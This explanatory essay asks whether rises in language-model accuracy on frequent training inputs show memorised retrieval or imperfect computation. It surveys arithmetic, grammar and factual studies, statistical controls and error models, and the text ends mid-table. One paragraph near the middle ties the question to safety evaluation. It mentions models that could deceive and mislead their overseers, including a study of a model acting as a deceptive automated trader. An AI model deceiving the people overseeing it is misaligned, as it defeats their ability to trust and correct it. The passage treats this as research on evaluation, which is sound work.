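# Learned Algorithms Whose Reliability Depends on Training Frequency

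## The argument from a frequency gradient to retrieval

A frequency gradient is a rise in a language model's accuracy as the inputs, answers or task types become more common in its training data. Researchers have found such gradients in arithmetic, grammar, factual questions and comparisons between countries. Many have taken them as a sign that the model recalls stored answers instead of working them out. The opposing view is that a model can work answers out by a sound method and still make more mistakes on material it rarely met in training. Which view is right affects how well we should expect a model to answer questions that its training data do not contain.

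### Training, frequency and circuits

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The largest model in the OLMo-2 family, whose training text is public, processed about five trillion tokens in its main stage of training. The procedure treats a line such as "23 × 18 = 414" like any other text, and a network can lower its error on that line either by storing it or by learning to multiply.

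Some words appear in text far more often than others. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes Zipf's law as a good approximation for many collections of text. Under this law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Names also vary widely in frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 441 million mentions of China in the OLMo-2 training text and 6.8 million of Luxembourg, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Each mention is another chance for training to adjust how the network processes the name.

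Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in successive layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of artificial neurons (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which feeds later layers. A circuit is the set of these components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph. Its nodes can be components or features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept such as "Texas" or "ends in 9".

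Calling a component a "circuit" does not establish whether it follows a procedure or retrieves stored answers. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reserve the word for components that implement a procedure, as opposed to memorized facts, but the wider usage also includes components that only store answers.

### Retrieval, computation and the mixed account

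Retrieval means producing an answer that the model has stored for a whole question, or for a near copy of it, without deriving the answer from the question's parts. For example, the training text may include a worksheet with the question "What is 23 times 18?" Training may have linked "23 times 18" to "414" much as it links "the capital of France" to "Paris", but that link would not help the model answer 23 × 19.

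Computation means deriving the answer from the parts of the question, using operations that also work for combinations never seen in training. For example, 23 × 18 can be computed by adding 20 × 18 = 360 and 3 × 18 = 54 to get 414. The same operations give 437 for 23 × 19, even if that product never appeared in the training data.

On the mixed account, one model has both routes and uses either or both on a given question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model. The team traced how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path ran from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, while another ran straight from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered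 "Sacramento", so the two-step path influenced the output. Queloz and Beckmann think this kind of overlap is pervasive in language models. If they are right, a common question may have both routes to its answer while a rare one has only the two-step route. Reliability would then rise with training frequency even though the model can compute.

Retrieval and computation overlap, because a computation can look up stored facts at each step. A person who multiplies 23 by 18 on paper recalls 3 × 8 = 24 from a memorized table. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another contained a feature that worked as a lookup table entry for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together the pathways gave 95. The same lookup feature was active when the model predicted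 a finishing time in a table of astronomical measurements and the publication year of a journal volume. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The entry is a memorized fact, but the model can use it for sums it may never have seen. The distinction therefore depends on whether the model has a stored final answer for the whole input.

A model can also compute answers without an elegant algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in several models to a sparse set of neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as activating when a number falls within a certain range. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than robust algorithms or memorization. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) responds with evidence of a more orderly mechanism, with separate circuits for the units, tens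 and hundreds digits. Either mechanism counts as computation to the extent that it gives right answers for new combinations of numbers, though loose heuristics may do so over a narrower range.

Whether a model computes its answers is a separate question from whether it computes them as people do. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish matching people's answers from matching their method, and point out that a lookup table for multiplication could match the answers without matching the method. A model can also compute by a method people don't use, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds.

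### The argument and its appeal

The argument from a gradient to retrieval has a simple form:

1. A system that reasons its way to an answer is indifferent to frequency: it does as well on rare inputs as on common ones.
2. The model does better on common inputs.
3. So the model is not reasoning its way to its answers.

People who make this argument usually also assume, without saying so, that a model that is not reasoning must be retrieving. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, a study of arithmetic, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) came close to stating the first premise, though they disclaimed any causal conclusion. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) still makes the inference, citing models' trouble with rare task formats and uncommon entities as a sign that memorization strongly influences their behaviour.

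The inference from a frequency gradient to retrieval is persuasive for several reasons. A gradient appears where retrieval is the only possible route. Nobody can derive a stranger's birthplace from the letters of their name, so a model that reliably gives the right one must have stored it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B, whose training data is public, answers factual questions more accurately when their subject is more frequent. When the same pattern turns up in arithmetic, it is reasonable to suspect the same cause. Training also favours storage, since a question that is common in text often appears with its answer. Finally, Razeghi and colleagues found some accuracy gaps of more than 70 percentage points between frequent and infrequent terms, which are hard to reconcile with competent calculation.

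The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati defends a version of the retrieval view for current reasoning models, which write out long intermediate text before they answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he describes what they do as "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. However, in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an open problem in mathematics whose answer could not have been in any training text. Strict retrieval therefore cannot fully explain what the strongest models do. Kambhampati's broader notion, in which a model stitches together pieces of remembered solutions, would partly count as computation. It remains disputed whether a particular model retrieves or computes its answers to a particular class of questions.

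The argument matters for AI safety because evaluators want to know whether a model can represent what someone else wrongly believes and whether it will deceive. A model that does both could mislead the people overseeing it. In the standard false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model must say where Sally will look. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, note that such stories are common in training text, so a model could answer correctly by remembering the plot. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) records the same objection to GPT-4's high scores. A similar doubt applies to deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which casts models as an automated trader, leaves open whether a deceptive strategy came from pretraining.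 An evaluator who sees better results on familiar plots may attribute the success to recall and expect the model to fail in situations nobody has written about. That expectation is falsely reassuring if the model tracks beliefs by a general mechanism, for which Sahin and colleagues report evidence in two open models.

### Three hypotheses about the model

The first premise holds for a pocket calculator but not for most things that calculate. A clerk who adds handwritten figures by a sound method will still get more totals wrong when the handwriting is unfamiliar. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) allowed for this possibility in their study of subject-verb agreement by separating three hypotheses that apply to any task with a rule.

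- **An ideal rule-follower** identifies every input correctly and applies the rule without error. Nothing about an individual word or number, its frequency included, affects the result.
- **An item-by-item learner** has no rule. It relies on a record of which items went together in training, and does badly on combinations that never occurred because the record has no entry for them.
- **A rule-follower with noisy observations** has the right rule but sometimes errs in the step before it, when it turns the input into the categories or quantities on which the rule operates. These errors are more common for rare inputs. If a model encodes 23 as some other number one time in five, it will miss about a fifth of the questions that contain 23, however well it multiplies.

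A frequency gradient rules out only a model that applies a rule without error. It shows that the model is not an ideal reasoner, but not that it isn't reasoning, since a model that applies a rule noisily could also produce a gradient. Other observations can distinguish such a model from one that learns each item separately. An item-by-item learner should fail on new combinations even when each part is common. A noisy rule-follower should handle them, and its wrong answers should coincide with errors in encoding the input.

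Wei and colleagues regard the ideal rule-follower and the item-by-item learner as largely theoretical extremes, and expect real systems to be hybrids. Noisy rule-following is one such hybrid. Unlike the mixed account, it needs only one route to the answer, which works less well on some inputs than on others.

### How far a gradient should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. For two rival hypotheses it reads:

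odds after the evidence = odds before × P(gradient | retrieval) ÷ P(gradient | noisy computation)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a gradient if the model retrieves, divided by its probability if the model computes from noisy observations. If, for illustration, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, the ratio is about 1.19, and someone who began at even odds should move to a probability of about 54% for retrieval. To reach 90% from the same start, they would need a ratio of 9, so the probability of a gradient under noisy computation would have to be only about 0.11. They would then have to believe that models that compute imperfectly rarely do worse on unfamiliar material.

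Gradients can look more decisive than this when the ideal rule-follower is included as a third hypothesis. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third, and the ideal rule-follower has a 0.02 chance of showing a gradient by accident, then observing a gradient lowers the probability of the ideal rule-follower from 33% to about 1%. Retrieval rises to 54% and noisy computation to 45%. The gradient is strong evidence, but almost entirely against the ideal rule-follower, a hypothesis that few people hold about neural networks.

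The 0.8 is a judgement. One reason to keep it high comes from Chan and colleagues, who trained small models to say which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country with more mentions. With enough examples of the task, their choices came to follow the true areas, but accuracy stayed higher when the larger country was also the one mentioned more often. This evidence is only suggestive, because the main experiments tested country pairs that could also occur in training, so the models may have memorized some of the comparisons.

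On the same illustrative numbers, a flat accuracy curve would be more informative than a sloping one. A flat curve has probability 0.05 under retrieval and 0.2 under noisy computation, so observing one would lower the probability of retrieval from 50% to 20%. Razeghi and colleagues suggested that the absence of a gap in accuracy between frequent and rare terms may be a necessary condition for claiming that a model reasons, though probably not a sufficient one. If noisy computation counts as reasoning, the absence of a gap is not necessary either, but it would still be evidence that the model reasons.

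Finding gradients in several tasks adds less evidence for retrieval than the same number of independent results would. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the probability of retrieval from 50% to about 85%. But gradients in addition, multiplication and unit conversion are not independent, because the same model handles the same numbers in all three. Once one gradient has been found, both hypotheses make the others likely. The details of a single gradient can provide stronger evidence. If accuracy rises with the frequency of the whole question but not with the frequency of its individual numbers, that pattern is much more likely under retrieval than under noisy computation.

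## Measuring the gradient and ruling out other causes

An evaluator has to establish that a frequency gradient exists before asking what causes it. This requires counting how often the inputs occur in the training data, measuring accuracy on common and rare inputs, and having some evidence that the common inputs are not simply easier.

### What to count

A question such as "What is 23 times 18?" has several frequencies:

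- **Component frequency** is how often one part occurs, such as the number 23.
- **Combination frequency** is how often 23 and 18 occur near each other. A stricter version also requires the answer, 414, to be nearby.
- **Task-type frequency** is how often the training text contains questions of this kind, whatever the numbers.

The choice of what to count matters because retrieval and noisy computation depend on different counts. To store the answer to 23 × 18, a model needs text in which the numbers and the answer occur together, whereas its encoding of 23 can improve with any text that contains 23. These counts are correlated, since a common number also appears in more of the common pairs. An evaluator should therefore record several counts and check which predicts accuracy with the others held constant.

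Even counts of components and their combinations can miss the effect of order. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, asked OLMo-2 models questions such as whether Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, and then swapped the names. Both versions have the same answer and contain the same two names, so their component and combination counts are identical. The models still confirmed more of the facts when the much more frequent name came first. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference. This may be because text about a famous person mentions obscure relatives more often than the reverse, which only a count that respects order would detect.

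### The 2022 arithmetic study

Later work followed the approach of Razeghi and colleagues, who chose models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text from 22 sources, so that they could count how often numbers appeared in the training data. Their main model was GPT-J-6B, which has six billion parameters. In the first version of the study, the first operand was a number below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which gave 5,000 questions for each operation. The team counted two numbers as occurring together if they were within five words of each other. Most prompts began with a few solved examples, and the team averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

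They summarized each gradient as a performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

For component frequency, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the questions that shared a first number, ranked the numbers by their count in the Pile, and compared the two ends of the ranking. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B had these results:

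| Operation | Accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

The gap is widest when the count includes the answer, as expected if the model is retrieving answers. However, a ranking of thousands of pairs can also separate easy questions from hard ones more finely than a ranking of about a hundred numbers, so the gap would probably widen somewhat even without retrieval.

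The team also varied the type of task by replacing "plus" and "times" with "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from the examples. With two examples, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 7.8% for addition and from 35.9% to 3.1% for multiplication, although the numbers came from the same range. The new format is rarer in text, but the task is also harder, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of task-type frequency.

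When GPT-J-6B converted decades to years with eight examples in the prompt, it showed no accuracy gap between frequent and infrequent numbers. This is a ceiling effect. The model was right 99.6% of the time, so the gap could not have been much more than 4 points even if every error had involved the rarest tenth of the numbers. With two examples, accuracy was 76.5% and the gap was 38.8 points. The result with four examples is more informative. Accuracy was 96.7%, so the gap could have reached about 33 points, but it was only 2.9 because the few errors were not concentrated on rare numbers. Razeghi and colleagues suggested that the task is simple enough for the model to generalize, since it only requires adding a zero, though they acknowledged that they might have counted the wrong thing.

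Gaps also disappear when accuracy is near zero. Without any examples, the model converted minutes to seconds correctly 1.3% of the time, and there was no gap by number and unit because it failed on nearly everything. Percentage points are a poor measure near either extreme. A fall from 99% to 96% quadruples the error rate, while a fall from 60% to 57% raises it by less than a tenth. Error rates or odds are therefore worth reporting alongside the gap.

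Razeghi and colleagues wrote that they were "not making a causal claim" and might not have eliminated every confounder. They also noted that even the rare numbers in their tests occurred millions of times in the Pile. Their gradient therefore covers only common to extremely common numbers, and does not show how a model performs on numbers that rarely appear in its training data.

### What survived the removal of memorized answers

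The published version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), used operands from 0 to 99 for both terms. With two examples, accuracy was 25.5% on multiplication, with a gap of 69.2 points, and 80.6% on addition, with a gap of 29.2 points.

This version added a test of whether memorized answers could explain the gradient. The team had found that accuracy rose with how often both operands and the answer occurred together. They therefore removed the combinations that the model answered correctly more than 85% of the time, treating them as probably memorized. Accuracy on the remaining questions still depended strongly on the frequency of single numbers and of pairs.

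This result counts against the simplest retrieval account. If the gradient came only from answers the model had stored outright, removing those answers should have flattened it. But accuracy still depended on the frequency of single numbers, as expected if the model computes answers noisily. The result still favours computation only modestly, because the filter selected questions by the model's accuracy, not their frequency. It would also have removed answers the model computed reliably, and it kept any answer the model had stored weakly and produced only half the time. A cleaner test would remove every question whose numbers and answer occur together anywhere in the corpus, then look for a gradient in the rest.

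Razeghi and colleagues considered whether GPT-J could multiply but failed to recognize the rarer numbers. They doubted this because all of the numbers appeared so often in its training data, and added that a model unable to identify numbers would lack numerical reasoning anyway. The second point concerns what counts as reasoning and does not show that the model retrieved its answers. Later evidence weakens the first point. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that some arithmetic errors are explained by imprecise number embeddings, the vectors that first represent each number in a model, and that correcting these embeddings raised accuracy. Whether the imprecise embeddings belong to the rarer numbers is a separate question.

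### Which corpus to count in

The best corpus is the one the model trained on, and a few developers publish theirs. The main obstacle is size. He et al. worked with Dolma, the 11-terabyte collection that accompanies the OLMo models. A plain text search for 100 names took 20 hours, and a compressed index of the whole collection cut this to 20 minutes. Most people and places have several names, so the team added up the counts for every known alias. This can overcount when an alias has other meanings, such as "us" for the United States.

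Frequency can also be counted in either words or tokens. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) recommend words, because token counts depend partly on where a tokenizer splits the text. Words are the better unit for comparing models with different tokenizers, but token counts also matter for a hypothesis about one model's encoding. For example, if a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 8,347 may be a rare number made of four very common tokens.

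Most developers keep their training data secret, so researchers often substitute a public corpus. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, He and colleagues tried counts from Dolma, without knowing how much it overlapped with those models' training data. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different web collections and compared each collection's word frequencies with those of standard benchmarks. All the collections contained nearly all of the benchmarks' words, but in different proportions. For the largest models, the collection with proportions closest to a benchmark's gave the highest accuracy on that benchmark, in all eight benchmarks plotted. This does not prove that word frequency was the cause, because the collections also differ in genre and quality. But it does show that the word frequencies a gradient study has to estimate can differ between two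 reputable collections.

Popularity is another substitute. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo-3. They compared the counts with Wikipedia page views, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation:

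| Items | Wikipedia page views | OLMo-3.1-32B's own comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Rarest 200 of each type | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Most common 200 of each type | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Page views can separate famous items from obscure ones, but they are almost useless for ranking obscure items against each other. Even the 0.76 is inflated, because the sample contains only the two extremes. The right-hand column comes from asking the model which of two items is more popular. That works somewhat better but introduces circularity, since a model that has learned little about an item may both rank it low and answer questions about it badly.

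For ordinary words, researchers can estimate training frequency from published frequency lists. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a study of grammar, used such a list and checked it against each model's behaviour. All seven base models (those without further training to follow instructions) assigned steadily lower probabilities to sentences as the words in them became rarer on the list. This check cannot recover the true counts, but it can reveal a list that is unrelated to a model's training data.

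### Why common inputs may be easier

Frequency correlates with other properties that affect accuracy. Small and round numbers are common in text and easy to calculate with. For example, multiplying 18 by 10 takes fewer steps than multiplying it by 23. The numbers in the 2022 study ranged from single digits to 99, so size and roundness may account for part of the study's accuracy gap.

Number size may partly explain a well-known result on mathematical reasoning in language models. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark took 100 published school mathematics problems and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Its creators found that models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants also contained larger numbers than the originals.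 They retested 20 models and found a statistically significant change in eight. After they allowed for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

Tokenization can also cause differences that look like effects of frequency if the tokenizer keeps common numbers whole and splits rare ones. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), a study of how models acquire arithmetic, found that splitting numbers into single digits reduced the median number of training tokens needed to reach 90% accuracy from 205 million to 31 million.

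Rare words bring similar problems. They are often longer, and tokenizers break them into more pieces. White and Arase's sentences with very rare words had about as many words as those with common ones, but averaged 14.0 tokens instead of 9.7. Many rare words are also names, and a capital letter often changes the token. Test questions with rare words can also be worse questions. Three native English speakers judged a sample of White and Arase's sentence pairs. On the types of sentence where models had declined, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%, when the words were rare, counting only the pairs on which they were willing to decide.

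In some tasks the more frequent answer is usually the correct one. Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its number of mentions. A model could therefore do fairly well at naming the larger of two countries by always choosing the one mentioned more often. Pairs that break the pattern help detect this. France, for example, has about three times as many mentions as Brazil in the OLMo-2 corpus but is much smaller. Asking which country is smaller also helps, because the one mentioned more often is then usually the wrong answer.

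### Matching and regression

The most direct way to rule out difficulty as a cause is to compare common and rare inputs of equal difficulty. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 200 multiplication questions with common numbers and 200 with rare ones. A question is easy if one of its numbers is a single digit or a multiple of ten, and hard otherwise.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
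|---|---|---|---|
| Common numbers | 152 of 160 (95%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Rare numbers | 36 of 40 (90%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |

The model's accuracy is 30 points higher on common-number questions than on rare-number questions. But four fifths of the common-number questions are easy, compared with one fifth of the rare-number questions. To match the two groups, the evaluator draws 40 easy and 40 hard questions from each. If accuracy on each group's easy and hard questions stays the same, the model gets 77.5% of the common-number questions right and 70% of the rare-number questions. The gap shrinks to 7.5 points, so three quarters of the original gap came from the different mix of easy and hard questions.

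Matching makes the estimated gap less precise because it discards data. With 80 questions in each group, the standard error of the matched gap is about 7 points, so these invented results are compatible with no frequency effect. Matching can also widen a gap. When White and Arase matched their sentences on token length, they kept about a third of them, and the average drop in accuracy between common and very rare words rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

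A regression can use all the questions. It estimates how accuracy changes with frequency while holding other measured properties constant:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × log(frequency) + c × difficulty + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and b is the frequency effect that remains after allowing for difficulty. There can be several difficulty terms, such as the size of the numbers, the number of carries and the number of tokens. Using log-odds also reduces the distortion near 0% and 100%.

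The last term, u, makes this a mixed-effects model. It allows each item, such as a number or a problem template, to be easier or harder than its measured properties predict. Without it, the regression treats repeated questions about one item as independent evidence. The first version of the 2022 study had 5,000 multiplication questions but only about a hundred first numbers, so each end of the ranking by first number contained about ten. If a few of those ten were unusually easy for an unrelated reason, asking thousands of questions would not average out the effect. Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Długosz and colleagues avoided it by allowing each of the 100 original problems to have its own difficulty. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole problems, with all their variants, instead of individual answers.

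Controls can also remove part of the effect under study. Długosz and colleagues chose a measure of number size partly because larger numbers are likely to be rarer in training data, so adjusting for size may also have removed some of the effect of frequency. If size and frequency are almost perfectly correlated in a set of questions, no regression can separate them. The evaluator then needs new questions that include common large numbers, such as 1,000, and uncommon small ones.

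### Gradients in current models

White and Arase provide the most careful recent measurement. They tested Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models on 67 types of grammatical contrast. Each test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and a model passed if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. The typical word in the rarest set was about 160 times less common than the typical word in the most common set. Accuracy was lower on the rarest set than on the most common set, by between 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 points for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. These drops are much smaller than the gaps in the 2022 study, but the two tasks are too different to show that gradients have shrunk over time.

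The average drop in accuracy was small, but it varied widely by type of sentence. Accuracy barely changed on agreement between words, where the endings show which form is correct, but it fell by 14.1 points on one test of passive sentences. To know that "readjusted" can be passive and "flounced" cannot, a model must have learned whether each verb takes an object, which it cannot work out from a general rule. The drop is therefore largest where even a sound procedure would have to look up a fact about a particular word.

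White and Arase also examined grammatically linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object. In their most common set, 17.7% of these pairs never occurred in a large reference collection of American English, compared with 86.3% in the rarest set. Average accuracy was only 1.5 points lower in the rarest set. Accuracy would be expected to fall much more if the models relied mainly on remembered word pairs. The models' training data are far larger than the reference collection and would contain some of the missing pairs, but the result still favours a general grammatical procedure.

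The influence of frequency on answers to factual questions varies with the task. Chan and colleagues asked OLMo-2 models of four sizes which of two countries is larger. In all four, frequency was the strongest influence only briefly, near the start of training. Late in training, true area best predicted the answers of the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, while the two smaller models mostly chose by a country's position in the question. Results from He and colleagues on sibling and other relations show that a fully trained 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model can still be sensitive to frequency on a different task.

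These measurements all come from models with downloadable weights. For the strongest commercial models, outside researchers would have to use substitutes for the actual training-data counts. They would also need harder questions than those used in 2022, because a model that gets nearly every two-digit product right will show no accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, just as GPT-J-6B showed none when it converted decades to years.

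## Why a working algorithm can fail more often on rare inputs

A model that computes its answers can misread the question, make an error in one of the steps, or replace the result with an answer that was more common in training. Training frequency can affect how often each of these happens, so a model can be less accurate on rare inputs even if it has memorized no answers.

### Misread inputs

Take a rule-follower with noisy observations, which multiplies perfectly but sometimes misreads a number. Suppose that it reads a common number correctly with probability 0.99 and a rare one with probability 0.90. If misreadings are independent, and any misreading spoils the answer, then

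accuracy = e₁ × e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the probabilities of reading the first and second numbers correctly. Accuracy is 98% when both numbers are common, 89% when one is rare and 81% when both are. A perfect procedure thus has a gap of 17 points between common and rare pairs, and it fails almost ten times as often on the rare ones.

This kind of error, called noisy encoding here, depends on each number separately, so how often the two numbers occur together does not affect accuracy.

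Longer calculations give noise more chances to do damage. If a calculation has n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then accuracy is pⁿ. With the same two probabilities as before, the results are:

| Steps | Common inputs (p = 0.99) | Rare inputs (p = 0.90) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| 6 | 94% | 53% | 41 points |
| 25 | 78% | 7% | 71 points |
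| 100 | 37% | 0% | 37 points |

The gap between the failure rates on rare and common inputs peaks at about 25 steps. It then narrows because the model already fails on nearly all the rare inputs and is starting to fail on the common ones. A sound procedure can therefore produce a very large gap if it has many steps.

Misreading the first number only partly accounts for the 77.6-point gap that Razeghi and colleagues found in GPT-J-6B's multiplication accuracy when they ranked questions by how often that number appeared in the training data. GPT-J answered directly, without writing out steps. If misreading caused the whole gap, the model would have to misread the rarest first numbers more than three quarters of the time, which is unlikely for numbers that appeared so often in its training data. Unreliable multiplication probably contributed too.

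### Errors that build up

The formula pⁿ assumes that each step fails independently. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula of this kind fits real errors poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers and reversing lists. They propose that a model's attention has the same small inaccuracy for every token it processes, so the errors are correlated and add up. Under this proposal, the model outputs a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

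Their formula has two adjustable quantities. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, q. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where c is the length of the problem. Accuracy stays near 100% for short problems and then falls steeply. Raju and Netrapalli varied the length of the problems, not the training frequency of their contents, but their formula suggests what would happen if rare inputs were noisier. For illustration, let r be 0.0004 for common inputs and four times as high for rare ones:

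| Length | Common inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | over 99% |
| 25 | 98% | 63% |
| 50 | 63% | 22% |
| 100 | 22% | 6% |

At length 10 a ceiling effect makes the gradient almost invisible, although rare inputs are four times as noisy.

In one of the eight tasks, the Tower of Hanoi, models failed even though the prompt contained an explicit algorithm for choosing each move. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the disk labels to exclude memorized solutions. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve that the noise formula predicts. An earlier study had described this collapse as a failure of reasoning. The models may not have followed the algorithm at every length, but the smooth decline is easier to explain by accumulating errors than by the lack of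 a method.

### The pull of common answers

A model can also compute the right result and then output something else, because training has raised the probability that it assigns to tokens that are common in text. This output prior, a standing preference for common answers, competes with the result of the computation. By Bayes' rule:

P(answer given question) ∝ P(question given answer) × P(answer)

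The first factor on the right is the evidence from the question, and the second is the output prior. Suppose that the computation leaves two candidates and the evidence favours the right one by 0.9 to 0.1. If both candidates are equally common in text, the right answer gets a probability of 90%. If the wrong one is 20 times as common, the right answer gets

0.9 × 1 ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.9 ÷ 2.9 = 31%

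If instead the right answer is 20 times as common as its rival, its probability is over 99%. The computation is equally good in all three cases. Researchers often set a model to always output its most probable answer. Such a model would choose the common candidate every time, even when the rare one is correct.

Strong evidence overcomes the prior. If the computation favoured the right answer by 0.999 to 0.001, a rival answer 20 times as common would lower the right answer's probability only to 98%. The prior therefore matters most when the computation leaves doubt, which is also when noisy encoding causes errors. A rare input can weaken the evidence and so give the prior more influence over the answer.

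McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this argument to predict how language models would behave on tasks with exactly one right answer. If a network's estimates were perfect, the prior would not matter on these tasks, because the evidence rules out every wrong answer. But a trained network's estimates are never perfect, so some wrong answers keep a little probability, which the prior can increase. McCoy and colleagues expect the network to behave as though it calculated the two factors separately, because training rewards it for predicting text, but they do not claim that it actually does so.

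### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

Wei and colleagues tested both mechanisms on subject-verb agreement by changing a model's training data. They trained BERT, a model Google developed to fill in missing words, from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia so that they could count how often each word appeared. In each test they hid a verb and checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to the singular or the plural form. For example, in "The section [add/adds] nothing to the info", the correct form is "adds".

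Wei and colleagues used 23,298 natural sentences and about 7.5 million nonsense ones, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect." In a nonsense sentence only the subject indicates which form is right, so the model cannot rely on meaning or on other plural words nearby. They then separated the subjects and verbs that had shared a sentence in training from those that never had, and compared BERT's error rates with those of two simple rules that use only frequencies:

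| | Natural, seen pair | Natural, unseen pair | Nonsense, seen pair | Nonsense, unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Choose the more common subject-verb pair | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

A rule that relies on remembered pairs is wrong half the time on new ones. BERT did much better, though its error rate on natural sentences more than doubled when the pair was new. That may reflect some memory of pairs, but unseen pairs also tend to contain rarer words, so noisy encoding could explain part of the difference.

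BERT's error rate also depended strongly on word frequency, especially on which of a verb's two forms was more common. "Long" occurs 490 times as often as "longs" in the training text, mostly because it is also an adjective. On nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong 98.5% of the time when the right answer was "longs", and almost never when it was "long". Across all verbs, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one.

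These correlations could reflect either how common a verb form is in absolute terms or how common it is relative to its alternative, since a form that is high on one measure tends to be high on the other. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, and put back a controlled number. They trained a new BERT for each setting.

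In one set of experiments, both forms of each verb occurred equally often, from once to 10,000 times. The error rates on nonsense sentences were:

| Occurrences of each form | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 43.7% | 45.1% |
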